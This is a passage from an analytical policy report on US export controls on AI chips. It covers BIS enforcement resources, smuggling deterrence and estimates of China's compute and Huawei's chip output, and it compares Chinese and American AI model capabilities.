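If 25 officers spent a third of their time on AI chips, they could make 16 percent of the checks in the first case and 3 percent in the second. The draft's exemption for small, monitored installations would have reduced the number of checks needed, perhaps by a lot. Checking every buyer is also a stricter standard than BIS applies to anything else, and visiting far fewer buyers, chosen at random or by risk, can still deter diversion.

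The extra license applications would have been easier for BIS to absorb than the visits, but they would still have added strain. BIS handled about 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023, so the new ones would have raised the total by 6 to 32 percent, at a time when the average application already took two months.

The draft reportedly called for visits only to installations with more than 100,000 chips, which are few enough that BIS could have visited them all. But no case on Epoch AI's list reaches that size. The Supermicro allegations come closest, at about 80,000 chips, which the front company allegedly bought over many orders. Most of the other cases involve fewer than 10,000. A data center with 150,000 chips is hard to empty without anyone noticing, so the draft would have sent officers to the sites where diversion is least likely. It would have relied on written government assurances for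 buyers of the size that prosecutors usually find.

The narrower November rule is a better match for BIS's resources. Malaysia has 117 approved data center projects. Visiting each one twice a year would take 234 checks, about a tenth of the number 25 officers could make. BIS would also need enough spare capacity to follow smugglers who move to a country not on the list.

### More money

The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would nearly double BIS's funding to $450 million. The enforcement unit would grow from 299 positions to 669 and its officials abroad from 25 to 65. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the request includes 290 more enforcement agents in the United States and 57 positions to generate leads and support prosecutions.

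The idea has wide support. A letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged the leaders of both appropriations committees to approve the whole $215 million increase. Roll Call (2026) reported that Lutnick told a House subcommittee the new agents would pay for themselves in fines. That is plausible on the 2025 figures, since the enforcement unit would cost $179 million more a year and BIS imposed $324 million in penalties. But fine revenue is a poor measure of the agents' work. Fines come from solvent companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect, so an agency that needed them to justify its budget would have a reason to pursue a case like Cadence's rather than a front company in Kuala Lumpur.

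BIS asked for $303 million for fiscal 2026, and Congress gave it $235 million. The Megaspeed case may make the next increase harder to get. Senator Chris Van Hollen, the Democrat in line to chair the subcommittee that funds the Commerce Department, has said he is prepared to withhold money from the department. If the cut fell on BIS, it would weaken the work he accuses the department of neglecting.

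Sheppard Mullin points out that almost all the new money would go to enforcement and very little to licensing. BIS would hire 38 engineers and technical experts to help with both. Favoring enforcement is reasonable if the controls stay narrow, but a new worldwide license requirement would need many more people to read applications.

Improving BIS's data might cost less than hiring more agents. A House bill, H.R. 4920, would replace the bureau's main computer systems with a single one and have it analyze trade data and commercial records, according to Congress Docket. Epoch AI used public statistics to find the gap in Malaysian server exports, and BIS could look for such gaps every month.

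### Rewards for whistleblowers

Smuggling at scale takes many people, including sales staff, warehouse workers, freight agents and data center technicians, and some of them know that the stated buyer isn't the real one. In April 2025, Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informants between 10 and 30 percent of the fines resulting from their information. The Securities and Exchange Commission offers rewards in the same range for reports of financial fraud.

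A rough calculation suggests why information is worth paying for. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At the low end, a smuggler who buys $100 million of servers makes $50 million. If the chance of being caught is 25 percent, the penalty must exceed $150 million for the scheme to lose money on average. BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction, or $200 million here, which is enough. But if the chance is only 10 percent, the penalty would have to exceed $450 million, more than twice what the law allows. Raising the odds of detection deters smuggling more than raising the fine does, especially when the front company can't pay it.

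That last point is also the weakness of a reward tied to fines. An employee who reports a large American manufacturer might collect millions, while one who exposes an empty shell company would get nothing because there would be no money to collect. Paying rewards from a common fund, filled by fines in other cases, would solve this. The program would also have to protect people outside the United States, where most of the witnesses live and American laws against retaliation are hard to enforce. And BIS would need staff to sort good tips from bad, when it already has more leads than it can follow.

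### Duties on sellers

Nvidia and the server makers know more about where chips go than BIS does. Nvidia says it has deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but Huang conceded that not every customer or country would accept it. Even before any location check becomes compulsory, rules could require sellers to compare the number of chips a customer has received with the number the customer has installed, and to report a large shortfall. In the Megaspeed case, the two figures behind Bloomberg's story came from import records and Nvidia's catalog. If the seller had been required to reconcile them every year, officials might have learned of the discrepancy without the story.

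One objection to inspections by the seller is that it loses a customer whenever it finds smuggling. Its inspections can also fail for the same reasons as those by officials. Epoch AI lists a case in which a broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to confirm proper installation. Epoch AI still counts those chips among the ones that smugglers diverted and resold.

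Requiring companies to report facts is probably safer than requiring them to judge their customers, because BIS can much more easily punish a company for leaving 50,000 missing chips out of a report than prove that the company should have been suspicious. Smaller distributors would find the reporting costly, so a threshold of perhaps 1,000 chips would make sense, though it would exempt small-scale trade.

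### Pressure on transit countries

The November rule's threat of import restrictions may persuade governments to take smuggling seriously, because Malaysia and Singapore sell far more to the United States than the illegal trade could be worth to them. Malaysia had already acted. Since July 2025, it has required anyone exporting or transshipping American AI chips to notify the government at least 30 days in advance.

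However, pressure works only on a government that could do more. Singapore inspected Megaspeed alongside BIS and prosecuted people for lying about who was buying servers. It says it then waited for information that Washington didn't provide. If that is right, the United States was the slower partner in the most prominent case so far. Sharing evidence has fewer drawbacks than imposing a tariff, although it can expose intelligence sources or tip off a suspect with friends in the local government.

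### Do policy reversals weaken enforcement?

Since January 2025, the government has issued a worldwide rule and declined to enforce it, restricted the H20 and then allowed it, extended the Entity List to affiliates and suspended the extension, and opened H200 sales to China. Critics say these changes make the controls harder to enforce. On December 8, 2025, the Justice Department announced Hsu's guilty plea and described the chips he had smuggled as a danger to national security. The same day, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s, one of the models in the case, to approved customers in China.

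Such reversals do limited legal damage. To win a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the defendant willfully broke the law, which is harder when the rule is confusing. But shipping H100s to China without a license has remained illegal since October 2022, throughout the changes. Someone who hides a shipment's destination will also have trouble persuading a jury that he thought it was allowed.

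Epoch AI estimates that smuggling grew from 169,000 chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025. It attributes part of the growth to tighter controls, including the H20 restriction, which coincided with the $1 billion of sales that the *Financial Times* reported. Relaxing a control can shrink the black market by giving buyers a legal source. When the US government allowed the H20 again, demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall, although China's own restrictions on the H20 may since have revived it.

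Policy reversals discourage the people whose voluntary help BIS needs. A compliance officer who spent months researching the owners of every customer for the affiliates rule, only to see BIS suspend it after six weeks, will be slower to spend time and money on the next rule. A foreign customs service has less reason to search containers for chips that Washington might license in the next round of trade talks. The same small BIS staff that reviews licenses also has to write each new rule, explain it and answer questions about it.

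## The effect on computing power in China

Chinese companies get compute by importing chips lawfully, buying smuggled ones, renting chips in other countries and buying from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. US rules affect all four, even the last, because they also limit the factories, tools and memory that Chinese chipmakers can use.

### A supply account

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is the fullest public count and covers chips acquired up to roughly the end of 2025. It converts the chips to H100-equivalents based on their 8-bit speed, as Epoch AI's smuggling estimate does.

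| Source | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Chinese brands | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Subtotal inside China | 1.82 million | |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.84 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Lawful imports are the best documented, since the sellers are public companies. Nearly half of the lawfully imported compute comes from 1.5 million H20s, which are counted as equivalent to only 224,000 H100s. By memory bandwidth, the same H20s equal about 1.8 million H100s, so the table may understate how many users China can serve.

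The range for the total is wider than it needs to be because it comes from adding up the four low ends and the four high ends, as if every estimate were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range narrows to roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

A colleague at ChinaTalk separately estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their workloads and also arrived at about 2.8 million, though he said this involved a lot of guesswork. A reader pointed to a Chinese official's figure of 1,590 exaflops (a billion billion operations a second each) for the end of 2025. If that counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the subtotal for chips inside China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, or about a million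 H100-equivalents, excluding smuggled chips. This is close to ChinaTalk's total of 1.16 million for lawful imports and Huawei chips, but the two estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI.

The rental figure is the weakest. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* also estimates it, but gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. But the chips in a training cluster mostly exchange data with each other, and Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models in Southeast Asia.

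### The gap with the United States

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The five companies had about 14 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. That is nearly eight times the amount inside China, or five times the Chinese total if it includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

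Published estimates of the US lead in computing power vary. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang says the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, says nine times. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI alone used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, almost as much computing power as all the chips in China provided.

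The United States keeps its lead in computing power under most estimates. At the top of ChinaTalk's range, the five companies would still have three times as much compute as China. Only the highest rental estimate would reverse the lead, by giving Chinese companies access to more than half of the world's chips. That estimate is an upper bound, and the rented chips would still belong to American cloud companies.

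China's share of the world's compute also probably did not grow in 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents this year, more than the whole world had at the end of 2025, and Huawei to make 880,000. On those figures alone, China's share would fall from 9 percent to 6 percent. Smuggling could make up the difference. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports, based on its own data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is 1.0 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, depending on the mix of chip models. Even the higher figure would only bring China's share back to about 9 percent.

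It is unclear which source matters most, because smuggled chips could have supplied anywhere from less than half to more than twice as much compute as lawful imports. Chinese policy could also change the total quickly, since letting in the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would add a third to the compute that was in China at the end of 2025.

### What Huawei makes

Huawei is the largest Chinese maker of AI chips and, according to ChinaTalk, accounts for more than three quarters of the compute from Chinese brands. Estimates of its 2024 output differ widely. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites reports of 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis counted about 507,000 Ascend chips of all kinds, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Both Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis put 2025 output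 at about 800,000 chips.

Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million chips for 2026 and works out which memory each type could use. The last column uses Epoch's ratings of about half an H100 for each Ascend 950 and 0.8 of an H100 for each 910C.

| Chip | Number | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory | 340,000 |
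| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 40,000 |

By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in compute, or 6 percent at the extremes of the ranges. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s in 2026 (roughly 150,000 to 400,000 H100s), compared with 6.89 million B300 equivalents for the United States. The estimates differ by a factor of two or more, but Huawei is far behind Nvidia in all of them.

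Huawei again moved its chip schedule forward in September, announcing that the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, would arrive three quarters early, but it admitted that supply could not keep up (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). The Ascend 970 and 980 are due in 2028 and 2029 (ABC News, *Huawei unveils new chip technologies*, 2026).

### Equipment and yields

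Chip factories print circuits onto silicon wafers with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. None has gone to China, because the Dutch government has not allowed it. SMIC, the contract manufacturer that makes Huawei's processors, uses older machines whose light has a longer wavelength. To print fine features, it must expose the same layer several times and line up each pattern with the last, which takes longer and creates more chances for a defect. TrendForce (2025) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's judgment that repeated exposure probably lowers the yield, the share of chips that work.

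SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin, according to Epoch AI. SMIC is also slower than TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate of eight months from starting a wafer to finishing an Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC.

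Large chips suffer most from defects. If defects fall at random, then

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70 percent yield, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimeter. At that rate, 18 percent of 665 mm² dies, the size Huawei used in the 910C, would work, compared with 35 percent of 400 mm² dies. These yields are illustrative, as SMIC does not publish its own. Huawei chose two 400 mm² dies for the Ascend 950, even though each holds fewer circuits, because SMIC gets about twice as much working silicon from a wafer that way.

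SMIC's capacity for making processors is not the tightest limit. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calculated that Huawei's Ascend dies would need at most 20,000 a month in its baseline forecast. But phone chips and other AI chipmakers need the same wafers. One of those chipmakers, Cambricon, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

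### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit on China's production of AI chips. Samsung and SK Hynix supplied most of what Huawei used until the United States restricted sales to China in December 2024. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks in the last months before the restriction took effect. Each Huawei 910C chip needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips before production losses. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

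China's leading memory maker, CXMT, is only starting to replace foreign high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis, as cited by Epoch AI, expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to this memory by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it could make chips in 2028 with the combined computing power of about a million Nvidia H100s, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

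Epoch AI also considered scenarios more favorable to Huawei. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory as it could buy at home in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would rise to 11 percent of Nvidia's. If Chinese memory production grew 18-fold between 2026 and 2030, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still no more than 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. These forecasts depend on guesses about factories that don't exist yet, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of five or more for Huawei to overtake Nvidia.

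The Chinese government's own computing target is consistent with China remaining behind for a long time. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that the 2030 target would equal about 10 million H100s if it counts 16-bit operations. That would be less than half the computing power Nvidia is shipping in 2026 alone.

### Huawei's chips and clusters against Nvidia's

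Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and slightly more memory bandwidth. It has 15 percent of the speed of the B300, a current Nvidia chip, at 4-bit precision, and half the bandwidth. Epoch AI guesses that the 950DT costs about $20,000, half as much as a B300. At that price, a buyer gets the same bandwidth per dollar as with a B300 but less than a third of the arithmetic speed. Epoch AI expects the gap in arithmetic speed to widen to about 17.5 times in 2027. It doesn't expect a Huawei chip to approach Nvidia's B200, which came out in 2024, until late 2028.

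Huawei compensates for its less powerful chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 910C chips, which together match the computing power of about 300 H100s, while an Nvidia rack of 72 B200s matches about 164. A newer Huawei system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips. At that size, comparing total computing power overstates Huawei's performance relative to Nvidia's, because any chip in an Nvidia rack can exchange data with any other at full speed. The SuperPoD has eight groups of 16 racks, with 64 chips in each rack, and data moving between distant chips has to share links that may be congested. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to tell how much this slows the system.

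Huawei's software is another weakness. Its equivalent of CUDA, the software developers use to program Nvidia chips, is much less mature, so Ascend chips probably deliver a smaller share of their rated speed than Nvidia chips do. Supply figures in H100-equivalents don't adjust for this, so they may overstate the value of Chinese chips.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study Huawei's main AI data center, in Inner Mongolia. The center is one of the largest in China but has about 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2, the Tennessee site that they rank as the world's largest.

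In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack two layers of processor circuits, which fits more transistors into a given area without finer printing. It calls the method LogicFolding and intends to use it in an Ascend chip in 2030. Most of the tools for bonding the layers fall outside US export controls, which may be one reason Huawei chose this method. But Nvidia expects to ship its Feynman chips in 2028, made on a much finer TSMC process and reportedly also using stacked circuits.

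### How dies made by TSMC reached Huawei

US rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. Huawei got around them through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not on the Entity List at the time. Sophgo ordered dies from TSMC as its own product, and they ended up in Huawei's Ascend chips. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend chip and found a TSMC die. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

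By then, Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million of the dies, according to an estimate reported by The Decoder. Epoch AI says Huawei paid about $500 million for them, or roughly $170 a die. Particle News' *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips* reports that a later teardown of the 910C also found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Both companies said they had stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls.

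The supply account includes 600,000 910B chips, with one processor die each, and 650,000 910C chips, with two each. Together they need 1.9 million dies, or 2.4 million if a fifth are lost in packaging. The TSMC stockpile could have supplied all of them. SMIC made some of the dies, so TSMC's actual share was smaller, but much of the compute from nominally Chinese chips through 2025 relied on foreign-made dies and memory.

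### What the foundry rule would catch

The due diligence rule of January 2025 was a response to this case. It presumes that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip. One way to rebut the presumption is for a trusted packaging company to confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

The Sophgo order would probably have failed that test. Nvidia's A100, made on a similar TSMC process, has 54 billion transistors on 826 mm². At the same density, a 665 mm² die would have about 44 billion. A 400 mm² die like those in the Ascend 950 would have only about 26 billion, so counting each die separately would miss it. The rule counts the transistors in the whole package, so it matters a lot who does the packaging, because a dishonest packager could report one die and install two.

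The November 2026 rule reduces reliance on such statements for designers that BIS has not approved or authorized. Morrison Foerster notes that the effect depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. Sophgo was openly Chinese, so a similar company would find it harder to place an order. A front company headquartered in a country BIS trusts, with no Chinese parent on paper, could still try. To catch it, TSMC would have to ask why an unknown startup wanted hundreds of thousands of large processors.

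### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics say the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers that subsidies could not attract. Castellano (2026) makes this case to investors in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, and Nvidia has made it to Congress for years.

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the US export rules of October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and a second in 2019, with about 343 billion yuan between them. The Lexington Institute's *Race For The Future* dates President Xi Jinping's plan to overtake American technology to 2015, the year of the "Made in China 2025" program. Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019, and SMIC was shipping a 7-nanometer chip for bitcoin miners by 2021. Some of these efforts followed earlier US sanctions on the telecom company ZTE in 2018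 and on Huawei in 2019.

Spending did rise afterward. A third national fund, set up in 2024, was as large as the first two together. According to the industry association SEMI, sales of chipmaking equipment in China grew from $28 billion in 2022 to $50 billion in 2024, while sales in the rest of the world fell. Chinese companies were buying machines while they still could, so the critics are probably right on this point. However, much of the equipment went to factories that make older kinds of chips.

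There is little firm-level evidence. Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and his colleagues found in 2024 that after export controls, American suppliers lost $130 billion in market value and dropped Chinese customers, including some the controls did not target. Chinese suppliers could have replaced them, but the paper does not measure whether Chinese chipmakers did.

Huawei's shipments roughly tripled between 2024 and 2026 on SemiAnalysis' and Epoch AI's figures, but TSMC dies and Korean memory supplied much of the growth. Huawei also does not lack customers. Hart describes a reported plan by DeepSeek to install 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, which would take half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. More demand therefore does little to raise Huawei's output in the short run, while restrictions on tools and memory directly reduce it.

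The argument is stronger for software and design. The more Chinese developers have to use Ascend chips, the more faults they find and fix, and the more Huawei learns about what to improve in the next chip. Qué!'s *Huawei y sus chips de IA* (2026) reports that Huawei is also developing a way to design AI chips without American software, and that the company promises leading performance by 2031. Huawei would have had less reason to do this if it could still buy the American tools.

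Beijing's policy makes the effect of US controls harder to isolate. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 and held back the H200 after Washington had allowed both, and Hart writes that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even where licenses exist. Some of the demand for Huawei's chips therefore reflects Chinese choices and would remain if US rules were looser. The Institute for Progress similarly argued that exporting better chips would add to China's computing power and probably do little to slow its move to domestic chips. Critics can reply that Beijing distrusts American supplies only because Washington has cut them off before.

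*Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2 by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specializes in China, allows a rough test of how much this matters. It estimates how many times more compute the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese firms could use, including compute they rent.

| US policy | Weak growth in Chinese chipmaking | Strong growth |
|---|---|---|
| Looser: Chinese companies rent from American clouds | 5 times | 3 times |
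| Stricter: strong enforcement and no H200 licenses | 17 times | 5 times |

If the critics are entirely right, strict controls would produce strong growth in Chinese chipmaking and loose ones would produce weak growth. The gap in 2030 would then be five times under either policy, but in 2027 it would be 12 times under strict controls and 7 times under loose ones. Strict controls would leave the United States with a smaller lead in 2030 than loose ones only if they sped up Chinese chipmaking by more than the whole difference between Rhodium's weak and strong cases. The critics' case could become stronger after 2030, because a Chinese industry with its own tools and memory would keep growing regardless of US policy.

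## The effect on Chinese AI models

Chinese companies have far less compute than American ones, but their best models are only about four to eight months behind. A shortage of chips explains some of that gap, but less money and experience might too, and Chinese developers have found ways to make up for the shortage. The effect of the controls on Chinese models is therefore much less certain than their effect on the number of chips Chinese companies have.

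### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, runs its own tests on Chinese models. Both use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test difficulty and model ability together, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. On CAISI's scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half the tasks, a model 400 points higher solves about 91 percent.

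From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the Epoch index was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) give similar figures for 2026:

| Test | Chinese model | Comparable American models | Gap at release |
|---|---|---|---|
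| Epoch index | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 7 months |
| CAISI, overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Models of about August 2025 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 4 months |

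CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls, which might give it a reason to play down Chinese models or to play up their danger. Britain's AISI has less at stake. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests in which the models had to attack three simulated computer networks. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI had estimated in July that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

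These gaps are as of each model's release. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about six months behind because American companies had released better models since October.

### Why the estimates differ

Kimi K3.1 Pro's measured gap with the leading model depends a lot on the choice of tests. The model, from the Beijing startup Moonshot, scored 55, three points behind the leader, on the older index shown in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis. On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version that gives 60 percent of the weight to tests with private questions or answers. Kimi scored 46 on it and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58, so the gap grew from three points to 12 without any change in the models.

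CAISI found the same pattern with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Chinese developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, or the private test may be harder and so show differences in ability more clearly. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent, so the test barely distinguished them. For similar reasons, it is hard to interpret the 2.7 percent gap between the two countries' top models that Caixin Global (2026) reported from Stanford University's AI Index.

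*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, explains another problem, which arises when analysts convert scores into months. A Chinese model rarely gets the same score as an American one, so the analyst has to compare it with the American model just below it, the one just above it, or a line fitted through all the American scores. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored 139 on the Epoch index. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 137 four months earlier, and its o1 had scored 143 one month earlier. R1 was therefore one or four months behind, depending on which of the two it is compared with.

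Epoch AI put the average gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026 at four months, or 8 index points. The open-weight leaders at the time were all Chinese, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). But the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes about seven months rather than four.

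### How the gap has moved since 2022

The United States was already ahead when the controls began. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before BIS issued the first rules, so the rules weren't the reason no Chinese company had a similar model at the time.

Since then the gap has widened and narrowed without a clear trend. It reached 14 months at its widest, shrank to four months or less with R1, and was back to about seven at the end of 2025. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) said it might rival the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. 佘's *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026) put the gap after K3 at about four months.

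From late July until Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on October 24, Chinese developers released only lighter, cheaper "Flash" models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released flagships. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. A nine-month gap would still be well within the range of the past three years.

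### What Chinese developers say about chips

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had narrower world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that a Chinese company had at most a 20 percent chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. He said OpenAI devoted a huge amount of compute to research on its next generation of models, whereas his team used most of its compute to serve customers.

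The developers' statements are good evidence that the chip shortage is real, but not of how many months it delays them. A developer who is behind has an obvious reason to blame the chips, but Chinese companies are also under pressure to show confidence in domestic technology, and DeepSeek gained little by making its admission in a technical report.

Rationing by Chinese AI companies supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek stopped letting business customers add credit to their accounts in February 2025 because it was short of servers. In January 2026, Z.ai cut daily sales of its coding subscription by 80%. However, Anthropic also put weekly limits on its heaviest users in 2025, even though no export rule keeps it from buying chips. Companies limit usage when demand grows faster than they can add servers, whatever the reason.

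### The delays of November 2026

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) has the most specific evidence on release dates. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but did not. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Both accounts come from anonymous people familiar with the companies.

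One of the sources attributed the delay at Z.ai partly to American companies' defenses against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. The new limits on renting chips probably didn't cause the delay, because they took effect only on November 19, but the same person said they could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it perform like models three or four times its size.

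If Moonshot is right about its own schedule, the effect would be large. Suppose its models are four months behind American ones at release and American companies keep improving at a steady pace. Just before its next release, Moonshot would be ten months behind on a six-month schedule and 16 months behind on a 12-month schedule. The gap between the countries would grow less, since other Chinese developers release models in between, but many of them rent chips abroad too. Moonshot's estimate also assumes that it loses all of its foreign compute, but the rule allows small rentals and lets operators apply for licenses for larger ones.

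### DeepSeek's efficient training

People who think the controls have failed usually cite DeepSeek first. The company trained V3 in 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips for a reported $5.6 million, and in January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3.

V3 was cheap mainly because it uses only a small part of itself at a time. It has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion of them are active for any one token. A standard approximation is

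training operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 trillion trillion operations. It would have taken 18 times as many if every parameter had been active. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits instead of 16 and wrote its software to work around the H800's slower links to other chips.

The $5.6 million is the cost of renting the chips for the final training run at $2 an hour each. It excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek pointed out. The company's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had also bought about 10,000 A100s before the controls began.

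DeepSeek's success is good evidence that the first version of the controls did not stop a capable Chinese company. It is much weaker evidence about tighter controls, because Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023. DeepSeek also released V3 more than a year after the last legal sales, so a model can be evidence of what the rules allowed when its developer bought the chips, not when it came out.

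Efficient training has since become normal in China. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for several well-known models show how little some Chinese developers used:

| Model | Release | Training compute (trillion trillion operations) | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
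| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 15 | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145 |

The figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max are speculative. Still, Kimi K2 Thinking apparently used about a sixteenth of GPT-5's compute and scored only 5 points lower, a gap equal to about four months of progress at the usual rate.

American developers can train models just as efficiently. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released seven months after R1, took 4.9 trillion trillion operations to train and scored about the same. Chinese developers may therefore be efficient out of greater need rather than special talent.

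### Training on Huawei chips

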